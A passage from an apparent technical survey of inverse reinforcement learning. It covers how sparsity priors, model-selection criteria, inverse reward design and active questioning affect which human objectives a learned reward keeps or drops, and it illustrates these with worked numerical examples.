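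A sparsity penalty can make an otherwise harmless error in the rationality parameter β matter. Behaviour in the Boltzmann model depends only on the product of β and the reward weight w, and a penalty of λ on w is equivalent to a penalty of λ/β on that product. An engineer who assumes half the true β therefore doubles the effective penalty. If the fit without a penalty gives a product of 0.3, soft-thresholding with a threshold of 0.2 reduces it to 0.1, but a threshold of 0.4 sets it to zero. Assuming that a person is more erratic than she is can thus remove her weaker objectives from the inferred reward.

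### People who are still finding out what they like

Most models also assume that the person's policy stays the same throughout the record. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its example is someone who tries various film genres before discovering that they like thrillers best. The observer sees only the choices, not how much the viewer enjoyed each film.

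What the observer can learn depends on how the viewer learns. The viewer may have no regret, which here means that their average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best genre, shrinks to zero. The observer can then do well by assuming that the viewer's latest choice is the best one. The total loss from this rule is at most 1 more than the bound on the viewer's total loss. But no algorithm is guaranteed to recover the full reward, and in the worst case its error never goes away. A viewer who settles on thrillers and never leaves them behaves the same whether comedies are nearly as good or unbearable, and a sparsity prior would set the values that these choices don't reveal to zero.

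The other possibility is that the viewer follows the Boltzmann model, using estimates of each genre's value that become accurate over time. The viewer then keeps choosing the weaker genres occasionally, and the frequencies are informative. Abdel Sadek and colleagues choose the reward whose predicted frequencies match the observed ones, so for genres a and b

R(a) − R(b) = (1/β) log(frequency of a / frequency of b)

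With β at 1, a viewer who chooses thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10% values thrillers about 0.7 more than comedies and 1.8 more than documentaries. The average error of this method provably shrinks as the record grows, provided the observer knows β and the sum of the rewards. The observer can learn about the weaker preferences from the viewer's mistakes only because it already knows what kind of mistakes they are.

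With a fixed planner, a zero in a sparse reward is only as trustworthy as the engineer's model of the person's mistakes. With a flexible planner and a penalty on the reward alone, any objective that the planner can imitate will be reclassified as a bias. Penalising the planner too stops it from explaining behaviour without a penalty, but the relative strength of the two penalties then determines what counts as a mistake. Testing on new behaviour can't set that ratio for Anna, because loyalty and guilt would lead to the same behaviour on Sundays. Asking her would help, provided the engineer has a model of how her answers relate to what she wants.

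## Setting the complexity of the reward from data

Once the engineer has settled on a model of the driver's mistakes, they still have to set the number of objectives. In most of the methods so far, that number depends on a penalty strength or a feature list that somebody chose without looking at this particular driver. Statisticians have several techniques for setting it from data instead, and IRL researchers have tried most of them. These techniques all compare how well simpler and more complicated rewards explain recorded behaviour.

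### Held-out journeys and held-out streets

Cross-validation needs a set of recorded journeys and a list of candidate values for λ. The engineer splits the journeys into groups, for example five. For each λ, the engineer fits the reward on four groups, computes the log-probability that the fitted model assigns to the remaining group, and repeats this until each group has been held out once. The engineer then chooses the λ with the highest average log-probability. Each journey has to stay whole within one group, because neighbouring seconds of a journey are nearly identical.

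For Ng and Russell's linear programme, Zhu and colleagues suggest setting λ just below the value at which the reward vanishes. This rule doesn't involve testing the reward in another environment. But their code can re-solve the programme for many values of λ with little computation, so an engineer could score each resulting reward in another environment and keep the best.

Using a different environment matters because, on the driver's usual streets, a reward with all its weight on parked cars predicts as well as an even split, with 0.4 each on parked cars and cyclists. Suppose she then drives on a street with cyclists and no parked cars, where she can pass close or leave three more units of space, and she leaves the space nine times out of ten. The even split predicts this choice with probability σ(0.4 × 3) = 0.77, and the reward that ignores cyclists predicts it with probability 0.5. After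 20 such choices, the likelihood ratio favors the even split by about 500 to 1.

One new environment may not be enough to judge a method. Shehab and colleagues used two new grids, and an earlier method for time-varying rewards came last in the grid with barriers, behind even the old policy, but second in the sticky grid.

Cross-validation also tends to keep too many features. The penalty shrinks large weights, which makes predictions worse, so the λ that predicts best is lower than the one that would remove the irrelevant features. Suppose that 4 of 20 independent features have large weights, the other 16 are irrelevant, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1. The λ with the lowest expected error is then about 0.086, which keeps about six of the 16 irrelevant features. Keeping too many features is the better error for someone worried about losing objectives. A true weight of 0.15,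 like the driver's concern for cyclists, drops out about 25% of the time at that λ, compared with 69% at λ = 0.2.

### A fixed charge for each feature

Information criteria avoid the need to hold anything back. They take the fit of each candidate model on all the data and add a charge for its size. With k features, n choices and a highest log-likelihood of ℓ, the two best-known are

AIC = 2k − 2ℓ

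BIC = k ln n − 2ℓ

and the model with the lowest score wins. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) estimates how well the model would predict new data of the same kind. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) approximates how probable the data are under the model once its weights are averaged over a prior.

Here are both criteria for a person whose choices an engineer has fitted with two, three and four features. The right-hand half of the table assumes ten times as many choices with the same fit per choice:

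| Features | ℓ, 200 choices | AIC | BIC | ℓ, 2,000 choices | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −90 | 184 | 190.6 | −900 | 1,804 | 1,815.2 |
| 3 | −88.5 | 183 | 192.9 | −885 | 1,776 | 1,792.8 |
| 4 | −88 | 184 | 197.2 | −880 | 1,768 | 1,790.4 |

With 200 choices from one person, BIC selects two features and AIC selects three. With 2,000 choices from the same person, both select four. An extra feature has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 1 to improve the AIC and by more than ½ ln n to improve the BIC, which is 2.6 for 200 choices and 3.8 for 2,000. The gain from a real preference grows in proportion to n, so it eventually exceeds both thresholds. BIC adds the third feature at about 400 choices and the fourth at about 1,460. The inferred number of objectives therefore depends partly on how many choices were observed. The number of reward switches that Shehab and colleagues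 recovered similarly grew with the length of the record.

An irrelevant feature raises the log-likelihood by only about 0.5 on average, regardless of how many choices are recorded. AIC selects such a feature about 16% of the time at any sample size, while BIC selects it about 2% of the time with 200 choices and 0.6% with 2,000. Even with 2,000 choices, the chance that BIC excludes every one of 1,000 irrelevant features is only about 0.3%. If people's values are not really a weighted sum of the listed features, both criteria will keep adding features to compensate for the misfit as the data grow, and the number selected may never level off.

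It is also unclear what n should count in IRL. The steps of one journey are not independent, so 200 journeys of 50 steps could mean an n of 200 or 10,000, giving a BIC threshold of 2.6 or 4.6.

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) used both held-out prediction and BIC to choose the number of reward functions for real animals. Its model assumes that a mouse switches between several reward functions, called intentions. In one dataset, thirsty mice ran through a maze with 127 junctions and a single source of water. The researchers fitted the model with one to four intentions on 80% of the 200 recorded runs. Prediction of the other 20% improved significantly as they added intentions, but BIC was lowest with two. They chose two, which looked like "thirsty" (go straight to the water) and "tired" (go back to the entrance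 and stay there). For mice with free access to water, BIC was also lowest with two.

Each intention has a separate reward for each of four actions at each of 127 junctions, or 508 numbers in total. If every number counts as a parameter and n is 200, another intention has to raise the log-likelihood by about 1,350 to improve the BIC. But "thirsty" is arguably a single concern, even though the model uses 508 numbers to describe it. Because the BIC penalty depends on the number of parameters, selecting by BIC can exclude an additional concern just because the model needs so many parameters to represent it.

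In another task, mice chose between two water spouts, and the researchers switched the rewarded spout whenever a mouse had learned which one it was. They used cross-validation to choose how many past trials the model should remember. The model predicted held-out sessions best with three trials and did worse with more because it overfit. BIC was consistent with either two or three intentions, and Zhu and colleagues chose three for "biological interpretability". They argue that researchers should be free to decide how finely to divide an animal's intentions, which is reasonable in a neuroscience paper. But if a machine were going to act on the mouse's behalf, whoever chose between two and three would be making a decision about the mouse's interests.

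### Priors that learn how many features matter

A spike-and-slab prior gives each weight some probability of being exactly zero (the spike) and otherwise draws it from a broad distribution (the slab). Unlike the Laplace prior, it says outright how probable it is that a feature matters. The inputs are the choices, the feature list, the width of the slab and the inclusion rate π, the probability that any given feature matters. The output is a posterior probability for each feature, with odds of

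π/(1 − π) × (average likelihood with the weight drawn from the slab)/(likelihood with the weight at zero)

Fixing the rate makes a strong assumption about how many objectives a person has. With 20 features and a rate of 0.1, the expected number of objectives is two, and the probability of eight or more is about 0.0004. The alternative is to put a prior on the rate. If that prior is uniform between 0 and 1, every number of objectives from 0 to 20 is equally likely, and the probability of eight or more is 13/21, or about 0.62.

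With the learned rate, the evidence needed to include a feature depends on how many other features matter to the person. Suppose the data have already shown which of the other 19 features matter. If none do, the prior odds that the last feature matters are 1 to 20, so the data must favour it by more than 20 to 1 before it is more likely to matter than not. If eight do, the prior odds are 9 to 12, and the data must favour it by more than 4 to 3. With the fixed rate of 0.1, the threshold would be 9 to 1 in both cases.

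This also helps with objectives that the demonstrations never test. A driver who has shown eight of 19 possible concerns and has never met a cyclist gets a 43% probability of caring about cyclists, where an L1 penalty would give zero. The 43% is a guess based on her other concerns, and it assumes that cyclists are on the list for the same sort of reason as everything else. That assumption fails if the engineer pads the list. Adding 980 features that clearly don't matter to the driver lowers the probability to 0.9%, though nothing about her or the cyclists has changed.

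The width of the slab also affects which features are kept. Suppose a weight is estimated at 0.3 with a standard error of 0.1, which most people would call good evidence that it isn't zero. If the slab has a standard deviation of 1, the data favour including the feature by 8.6 to 1. If it has a standard deviation of 10, the data slightly favour leaving the feature out, because the wide slab spreads its probability over enormous weights that fit badly. An engineer who widens the slab to be open-minded about the weights will therefore drop more features. The remaining difficulty is computation. Even 20 features have about a million possible subsets, so for long lists the algorithm has to sample among them.

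### Features that the algorithm builds

These methods all select features from a fixed list. The algorithm in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) also builds the list, using a version of the feature construction described earlier. It joins yes-or-no components, such as "a red object is less than three squares away", with "and" and "not", and infers how many of these compound features the reward needs.

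Their prior is the Indian buffet process. Here the components are customers walking along an endless buffet, and the compound features are the dishes. The first customer takes a random number of dishes, α on average. Each later customer takes each existing dish with a probability that grows with the number of earlier customers who took it, and the i-th customer then tries α/i new dishes on average. The number of dishes needs no upper limit. A separate switch turns each component on or off for the whole reward, using the learned inclusion rate described above.

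Someone still has to choose α, which affects how many compounds are expected before any behaviour is observed. With 128 components, the expected number is about 5.4 if α is 1 and about 16 if α is 3. Observed behaviour can change this estimate, but if the record is short, the result will still depend heavily on the prior.

Choi and Kim tested the method on grids strewn with coloured objects. The true reward was 1 near both colour 1 and colour 2, −2 near colour 1 only, and 0 elsewhere, so two compounds are enough to express it. On a 32 × 32 grid their method found four, while an earlier feature-building method called FIRL produced 21. Two of the four were exactly right. The others brought in colour 3, which has nothing to do with the reward, and as a result the inferred penalty for being near colour 1 alone is about 60% larger when an object of colour 3 is within nine squares. (The four come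 from the single most probable sample. The samples differ in how many features they have, so the features cannot be averaged.)

They scored each inferred reward by its expected value difference, which is how much true reward someone loses by following the best policy for the inferred reward instead of the best policy for the true one. They did this on the original grids and on ten new grids for each. The method beat FIRL. It matched a Gaussian-process method when the demonstrator acted optimally, and beat it when the demonstrator sometimes deviated from the optimal policy. On a simulated motorway, where the driver liked speed but slowed down near police vehicles, it did slightly worse than the Gaussian-process method.

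Choi and Kim also applied the method to 500 trips by San Francisco taxi drivers and report high accuracy in predicting their behaviour. The components described the type of road, the speed limit, the number of lanes, whether the street was one-way and how sharply the driver turned. The method can combine these in any way, but none of them records schools. If a driver avoided a street because of the school on it, the method would at best infer that the driver dislikes narrow streets.

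The Gaussian-process method comes from Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011). It drops the weighted sum altogether. The reward can be almost any smooth function of the features, and the prior says only that similar situations tend to have similar rewards. The similarity of situations x and y is

k(x, y) = β exp(−½ Σᵢ Λᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²)

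where Λᵢ is the relevance of feature i. If Λᵢ is zero, situations that differ only in that feature get the same reward. The algorithm learns the relevances together with the rewards, maximising the probability of the demonstrations times a term that favours simple functions.

Levine and colleagues also encourage sparsity here, by adding a penalty of log(1 + Λᵢ) for the relevance Λᵢ of each feature. The penalty rises ten times as steeply at a relevance of 0 as at a relevance of 9, so it discourages slight relevance but adds little for further increases once a feature clearly matters. They say that various penalties could be used and that this one gave the best results.

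Their grids resemble the ones that Choi and Kim used later. With 12 colours there are 24 distances, only two of which affect the reward. Given 16 or more paths of just eight steps, the method learned rewards that performed as well as the true one, even as the number of irrelevant colours grew. Levine and colleagues also ran maximum-entropy IRL with and without a Laplace prior. The prior improved the results, but a linear reward, however sparse, could not express "near both colours".

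However, the number of relevant features can differ from the number of objectives. If someone wants to be near colour 1 only when colour 2 is also close, two features are relevant, but it's hard to say whether she has one objective or two. When the reward is a general function, it may not contain a definite number of objectives. The fitting problem also has local optima, so the algorithm restarts from several random points, and different runs could in principle identify different features as relevant.

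### Selecting first and refitting afterwards

If shrinkage makes cross-validation choose a low λ, the engineer can remove the shrinkage by fitting with the L1 penalty, then refitting only the non-zero weights without the penalty. The large weights return to full size, so a high λ no longer makes predictions worse unless it removes a useful feature. The two-stage feature-selection methods described earlier have the same structure.

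Refitting restores only the weights that the L1 fit left nonzero. If λ is 0.2, the driver's concern for cyclists is still missing after the second fit. The remaining features may also absorb its effect. On streets where cyclists ride beside parked cars, the L1 fit might give parked cars a weight of 0.8 and cyclists zero, and the refit then raises the weight on parked cars to the full 1.0.

Refitting also inflates false objectives. With a standard error of 0.1 and λ at 0.2, an irrelevant feature survives about 5% of the time, when chance pushes its estimate beyond 0.2. The L1 penalty would then give it a weight of about 0.04 on average. The refit gives it about 0.24 and makes it look well supported, because the same data are used to select the feature and estimate its weight. Selecting features on one half of the journeys and refitting on the other half fixes this, because chance errors in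 the first half don't carry over to the second. However, standard errors are about 1.4 times larger in each half, and more small objectives fall below the threshold.

### Several rewards instead of one

Some researchers ask how many rewards a record of behaviour contains, rather than how many features one reward contains. Their motive, according to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), is that a single reward for a complicated task needs many parameters, and searching among such rewards is hard. The survey describes a method that splits the behaviour into pieces, each with a simple reward that works like a subgoal. The prior over possible splits is a Chinese restaurant process, which leaves the number of pieces open. Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012), use the closely related Dirichlet process for behaviour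 that may come from more than one reward function.

In the restaurant process, each new observation either joins an existing group, with a probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new one. Under the standard version's prior, the expected number of groups is about 5.9 for 200 observations and 8.2 for 2,000, so it grows with the length of the record regardless of what the person did. Zhu and colleagues give a practical reason to avoid such models for mice: the models often create redundant groups and switch rapidly between them, which makes the results hard to interpret.

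Multi-objective IRL gives the reward several components from the start. In Cherukuri and Lala (2025), *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, a theoretical paper, the reward is a list of d numbers, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and a person compares two policies by a weighted sum of them. The aim is to recover the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. For an error of ε and a failure probability of δ, the number of comparisons needed is of order

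d log(1/δ)/ε²

Cherukuri and Lala also give a lower bound of order d/ε², so going from 10 objectives to 1,000 multiplies the requirement by about a hundred.

The number of components, d, is fixed at the start. The proof also assumes that every component can already be measured, because it treats the comparisons as a regression on the differences in each component. If the components are hidden, their number cannot be inferred from one person's comparisons, because the choices depend only on the weighted sum, which can be split into any number of parts without changing a choice. A number can be inferred only if the weights vary between people or over time, and it is then the number of directions in which they vary. Shehab and colleagues infer such a number by looking for the lowest-rank set of rewards that fits the data. In the hypothetical village that disagrees only about quiet, that approach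 would find the one disagreement and lump the other 49 objectives together.

In his master's thesis, *Aligning AI with Human Norms*, Peschl (2021) gets several objectives in a simpler way. His algorithm learns a separate reward from each of several demonstrators and combines these with a reward for the main task. A person then compares pairs of behaviours to set the weights. In two small simulated worlds, a burning warehouse and a delivery task, combining demonstrations with comparisons used human feedback more efficiently than either alone. The number of objectives depends on how many demonstrators the engineer recruits. If one demonstrator shows both tidiness and care for bystanders, the algorithm learns them as a single objective, and later comparisons cannot trade one off against the other.

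### Prediction is not importance

A more basic objection is that nearly every criterion above selects features by how much they improve predictions of past behaviour, but an objective can matter enormously while barely improving those predictions.

Suppose that in one of 2,000 choices a driver brakes hard to avoid a child. A model without the objective of avoiding the child gives braking a probability of 0.5. Adding that objective can raise the log-likelihood by at most ln 2, or 0.69, however much she values the child's life. This is below the AIC threshold of 1 and far below the BIC threshold of 3.8, which would take two and six such incidents to pass. Suppose she also has a faint preference for the left of two identical lanes and takes it 55% of the time. Over 2,000 choices, including this preference adds about 10 to the log-likelihood, so both criteria would include it in the reward while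 leaving out the objective of avoiding the child.

An objective is more likely to meet the criteria if it explains behavior that was improbable under the rest of the model. If the driver was in a great hurry, so that the rest of the model gave braking a probability of only 1%, one incident could raise the log-likelihood by as much as 4.6, enough to pass both tests. Rare objectives therefore have a better chance of being recovered if people sometimes visibly give something up for them. But people arrange their lives so that they rarely have to, as when a careful driver takes a road that doesn't pass the school.

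Arora and Doshi make a related point about measuring error in IRL. Comparing two reward functions number by number is not useful, partly because nearly identical ones can produce very different behaviour. Comparing policies is better, but even a difference in one state may matter if the right action there is crucial to the task. They therefore also describe a measure of lost value, much like the one Choi and Kim used.

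The simulated test by Zhu and colleagues shows that a method can predict behaviour better than another and still estimate value less accurately for part of that behaviour. Their agent switched between heading for a goal and giving up. Their method predicted held-out behaviour better than the rival method from the maze study, but on the goal-seeking part its error in value was 5.58, against 2.97 for the rival at its best setting. The rival did poorly on the part where the agent gave up, so their method was better overall.

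### Weighting errors by their consequences

The obvious remedy is to make costly errors count for more. In place of the ordinary log-likelihood, the engineer can maximise

c₁ log P(choice 1) + … + cₙ log P(choice n)

where each c is the stake of the choice. If braking for the child gets a stake of 1,000 and every other choice a stake of 1, the incident can add 693 to the score, and no criterion will miss it.

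The natural measure of the stakes is how much worse the rejected option would have been for the driver, but computing that requires her true reward. In a simulation the experimenter has it, which is why Levine and colleagues and Choi and Kim could score their methods by lost value. For a real driver, the engineer might use the inferred reward instead. But if that reward currently puts zero weight on the child's safety, the inferred stake from that objective is also zero, so weighting by stakes won't correct the omission.

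Large stakes also make the record less informative. If one choice has a stake of 1,000 and 1,999 others have a stake of 1, the weighted record is about as informative as nine equally weighted choices. If she braked for a plastic bag she mistook for a child, or her foot slipped, that one event would dominate everything else the engineer knows about her. Weighting by stakes also can't account for a choice she never faced, because that choice has no term in the sum.

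*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws a similar distinction between two of its criteria. One counts only information that helps an apprentice act well, and the other counts any information about the reward. If the apprentice already knows to avoid a state, learning exactly how bad it is counts only under the second criterion, because it would improve the reward function but not the apprentice's behaviour. Ignoring such a state is sensible if the apprentice will stay in the same environment. In a new environment, where the only alternative might be another bad state, the exact value could determine the right choice. Weighting information by its consequences therefore requires a list of the situations the machine will face, and that list will be incomplete for a more capable machine.

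A cautious engineer could work with an upper limit on a feature's stakes instead of their true value. The limit is the largest weight that the data leave plausible for the feature, multiplied by how far the machine could change it, and the engineer would drop the feature only if this product is small. For the driver who ignored thousands of billboards, the largest plausible weight might be 0.02, so a route that changes the feature by eight units puts at most 0.16 at risk, and the feature is safe to drop. She never met any cyclists, so a Laplace prior with λ = 1 leaves weights of up to 3 plausible for them. The same eight-unit change then puts up to 24 at risk, which is too much to drop the feature safely.

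This rule doesn't require knowing her true reward, but it does require a feature list, a prior and a guess at what the machine can do. If the list had 1,000 features and her journeys never tested most of them, the rule would keep nearly all of the untested ones, often without any indication of whether she wants more or less of them.

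## Acting and asking questions when objectives may be missing

A household robot is clearing a cupboard and finds a box of old letters. Throwing the box away frees space worth 1 to the owner. The robot's posterior gives a 90% probability that she doesn't care about the letters and a 10% probability that losing them would reduce her reward by 20. Under the MAP reward, the letters have no weight, so throwing them away scores +1. Averaged over the posterior, the score is 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1, so the robot should leave the box alone.

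Asking her would be better still. If she answers reliably, nine times out of ten the robot can throw the box away and gain 1. The question is therefore worth 0.9 on average, minus the burden on her of answering. A robot that keeps only the MAP reward would value the question at zero, because it has no uncertainty to resolve.

Averaging doesn't always protect the letters. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that they come from someone she wants to forget, in which case she would gain 20 from being rid of them. The average score is then +1 again, although the chance of a serious loss is still 10%. To take account of that chance, the robot has to plan cautiously or ask.

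### A written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, plan cautiously around a reward that an engineer has written by hand. Their engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She has only maps with grass and dirt in mind, and the robot later meets lava. Her reward doesn't penalise lava, but on her maps a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced exactly the same behaviour. The method therefore treats the written weights w̃ as evidence about the true weights w*:

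P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward, on Alice's maps, of a robot that follows w̃)

Here β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. One approximation plans routes on Alice's maps using her reward, records their feature totals, and runs maximum-entropy IRL as if she had given β demonstrations with those totals. The weight on lava doesn't affect the likelihood, so its posterior equals its prior, as in the example of the driver who never met a cyclist.

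The robot then draws several sets of weights from the posterior and chooses the path whose lowest reward under any of those sets is highest. In the tests, the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. The cautious robot reliably avoided the lava when it had a feature for each type of terrain. It also did well without a lava feature when each square produced 50 noisy measurements and Alice fitted her reward to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain. All the methods did much worse when Alice defined her reward on the output of a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and the target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

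The same approach helps when features are correlated in training. In another test, two sensors gave the same reading for every training square but different readings for some new squares. Alice had put the weight on the sensor that misclassified those new squares as targets, so a robot that followed the written reward literally could head for them. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

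However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a cautious robot avoids good surprises too, such as a giant pot of gold. Its choice of path also depends on an arbitrary zero point. Suppose that two candidate rewards score one path at 5 and 3, and another at 1 and 4. The first path has the better worst case, 3 against 1. If the engineer measures everything relative to the second path, the first path scores 4 and −1 and the second scores 0 and 0. The second path now has the better worst case, although each candidate reward still ranks the paths in the same order. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' tests, the best zero point was the average feature totals from the training map, which makes the robot fall back on behaviour like what Alice expected.

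A sparse prior can also remove this caution. Suppose a spike-and-slab prior gives lava a 1% chance of having a nonzero weight, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the robot draws 50 sets of weights, the chance that at least one penalises lava is only about 22%. A Laplace prior is safer here because nearly every draw gives lava some weight.

The method assumes linear rewards, and it can't be expected to work unless the prior covers a reasonable approximation to the true reward. If the robot records terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of those three numbers is close to the true reward. All the tests were in small grid worlds.

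### Behaviour in more than one environment

Evidence from varied environments can reduce uncertainty about the objectives. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the method infers a common reward from them. The paper reports user studies in a grid world and on motion planning for a robot arm.

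*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) proves how much a machine can learn from a person who performs many tasks. The person's reward in each task is the sum of a known component, such as a bonus for parking the car, and a private component that never changes, such as a penalty for boxing in the neighbours.

If the machine can design the tasks, it needs only a few to learn a person's rewards. In every state, the person can either stay or move to a reference state worth 0, and the machine attaches a known bonus or charge to staying. Her private reward for that state plus the bonus or charge is at least 0 if she stays and at most 0 if she leaves. Each task therefore halves the range of possible rewards for every state at once. If the rewards all start between −1 and 1, seven tasks are enough to find each one to within 0.01, however many states there are.

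This result doesn't assume that most of the rewards are zero, so a machine with enough control over the tasks doesn't need a sparsity prior. But even a single demonstration has to show what the person does from every state, which means a million choices if there are a million states.

Usually the machine has to take tasks as they come. In that setting it proposes a policy, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal costs her more than ε. The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) in the space of weights that contains all the weights still possible, and it acts on the centre. Each correction rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the algorithm fits the smallest new ellipsoid around what remains. The guaranteed reduction in volume is about 4% per correction with ten features, but only 0.05% with 1,000. The total number of mistakes is at most

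2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d/ε)

for d features. With ε at 0.1, this is about 1,100 for ten features and 14 million for 1,000. The algorithm might do better in practice, but Amin and colleagues also prove that in the worst case any algorithm's mistakes grow at least in proportion to d.

Each of those mistakes is something the machine proposed or did that the person objected to. A badly parked car is tolerable, but the first mistake about cyclists could injure someone.

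Some weights, such as the weight on sunny days, stay hidden however long this process continues. Ignoring such a feature does no harm while every available policy produces the same amount of it, so the machine can go years without a correction and still make mistakes in the next place it works, where policies may differ in that feature. These theorems concern known features and assume that the true weights lie within the initial range.

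### Questions that separate the candidates

People can also compare options that they would never choose for themselves. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a flight-booking program whose user would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the program's reward until it picks the best flight on offer, which is non-stop and costs $7. She doesn't notice that she forgot about overnight flights, and the program later buys one.

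Seeing her choose the $7 flight again wouldn't help, so the algorithm asks her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stops. One leads to an $8 daytime flight and the other to a $6 overnight flight. She prefers the first, which suggests that avoiding the overnight flight is worth more than $2 to her.

The algorithm picks the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the uncertainty about the driver's answer minus the part that would remain if her reward were known. Suppose her weight on distance from cyclists is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. Asking whether she would rather leave three more units of space, when doing so takes no extra time, gains about 0.21 bits. If the extra space adds 1.5 units of time, the gain rises to 0.31 bits, because the two possible weights now predict opposite answers. If both options leave the same space, the gain is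 zero.

A sparse prior makes the machine less likely to ask at all. If the prior gives the cyclists only a 0.9% chance of mattering, as the one with the padded feature list did, the gain from the better question falls to about 0.01 bits, and almost any other question looks more useful. Information gain also doesn't measure the stakes. A machine that valued questions by their effect on its decisions, as in the letters example, could still find the better question worth asking.

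Mindermann and colleagues tested their method on simulated people, using 20 features and either a choice among 100 flights or a 10 × 10 grid. After as few as five small questions, the inferred rewards worked better in new environments than those from ordinary inverse reward design. In one test, the true reward depended on products of features, but the algorithm assumed a weighted sum. The questions narrowed its posterior around the wrong rewards, and its performance in new environments stayed poor.

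A comparison can therefore reveal an objective only if the model can represent it and the options differ on it. If the options don't differ, the engineer can often fix this by constructing new options or environments. Mindermann and colleagues suggest doing so for features absent from the training environment, whose weights their method can't infer.

Asking just before acting may also require far less information than writing a complete reward in advance. Marklund and colleagues' bound assumes that the proxy contains no information about the environment beyond what the true reward implies. In the simplified case with a million groups of outcomes, a machine could first find out which group it can reach and then ask only about that group. About 2.33 bits could then be enough, instead of 2.3 million. But the machine must describe the outcomes accurately, and the person must be able to judge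 them.

### Recent methods for choosing questions

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with demonstrations in which the person attended to some features and neglected others. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee might keep it away from the laptop but forget the people nearby. An earlier method from the same researchers uses the variation in the demonstrations to detect neglected features, and a language model filters out those that don't matter to the task. The new method keeps the posterior for the well-taught features, gives the neglected ones a flat prior and gives the irrelevant ones a narrow prior around zero.

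An L1 penalty would tend to set a neglected feature's weight to zero, whereas with the new prior, the next questions are mainly about that feature. In two simulated tasks, each with four relevant features and four distractors, the new prior improved normalised reward after five questions by an average of 13% over standard active learning.

In a study with simulated robot movements, the new prior also improved the reward inferred from twelve people's answers, and so did telling them which feature the robot was unsure about. But the researchers gave the method the correct sorting of features, so the study doesn't show what happens when the sorting is wrong. If the language model labels a real objective as irrelevant, the narrow prior would direct questions away from it.

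Directing people's attention also has a drawback. In the simulations with one neglected feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers no longer showed how much that feature mattered compared with the others. One participant was similarly unsure how much to prioritise the named feature. Merker and colleagues note that they have tested only tabletop tasks with few relevant features.

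Language-model assistants also have to decide which preferences to ask about. The web agent in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) has a complete catalogue of user attributes but doesn't know the user's value for every one. A language model selects unknown attributes and writes a question for each. It favours preferences that will be useful again, skips anything the user has refused to answer and must never guess a value. An unanswered question therefore leaves the preference unknown, whereas a sparse MAP estimate would set it to zero. But the agent can't select an attribute that is missing from the catalogue. An open question, such as whether anything else matters, could overcome this limit if the program can turn the answer into something it can measure.

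When the reward is a neural network, tracking the uncertainty in every parameter takes a lot of computation. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) trains the network on an initial set of comparisons, finds the main directions in which its parameters moved, and then tracks uncertainty only along those directions. This brings back a form of the low-dimensional assumption. If the initial comparisons never involved cyclists, the chosen directions may be unable to represent concern for them, in which case later answers couldn't add it.

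### Adding a feature after a correction

Suppose a car's model has no feature for schools. The car asks the driver ten times to choose between two streets that are equal on every feature in the model, and she avoids the one with the school every time. Every set of weights gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so the posterior doesn't change. But under the model, ten identical answers had only a 1 in 512 chance, which suggests that something is missing from it.

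*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2021) uses this kind of mismatch to trigger the learning of a new feature. In its example, a robot arm carries a cup over a laptop and a person pushes the arm aside. To check whether its existing features can explain the push, the robot first estimates β, which here measures how closely the person's behaviour follows a reward built from those features. Suppose there are only two paths, and the new one scores 2 less than the planned one on the known features. The person would choose the new path with probability 1.8% if β were 2, and 45% if β were 0.1. The push is therefore about 25 times as likely under the lower value.

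If β falls below a threshold, the robot asks for "feature traces" before it updates the reward. The person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance seems comfortable. The new feature should fall from about 1 to about 0 during this movement, so any two positions on a trace make a training example in which the earlier position has the higher feature value. Ten traces of 20 positions each provide 1,900 of these pairs, plus 90 that match the starts of different traces with each other and the ends with each other. A small neural network learns the feature from these pairs. The algorithm adds the feature to the reward with a weight of zero, uses the original push to adjust that weight, and plans a new path.

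A low β could also mean that the push was clumsy, which is the same problem as in Anna's case. The method assumes that a person who intervenes knows what she is trying to correct.

Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a physical arm with seven joints and in a simulated user study. They report that the learned rewards generalised better than those from a deep IRL method that used full demonstrations, and needed much less human input. Their expert taught the arm six features, including distance from a laptop and keeping a cup upright. Training on positions and orientations together was "surprisingly difficult" because of spurious correlations, so they used only one for each feature, which meant somebody had to know which one mattered.

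The method can learn a missing feature that isn't on a predefined list, but only if the network can compute that feature from the robot's raw measurements. It also needs a person to correct the robot, so it can't recover an objective if nobody notices the robot neglecting it. A sparsity penalty could remove the newly learned feature if a single corrective push supports only a small weight on it.

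### Protecting what the reward leaves out

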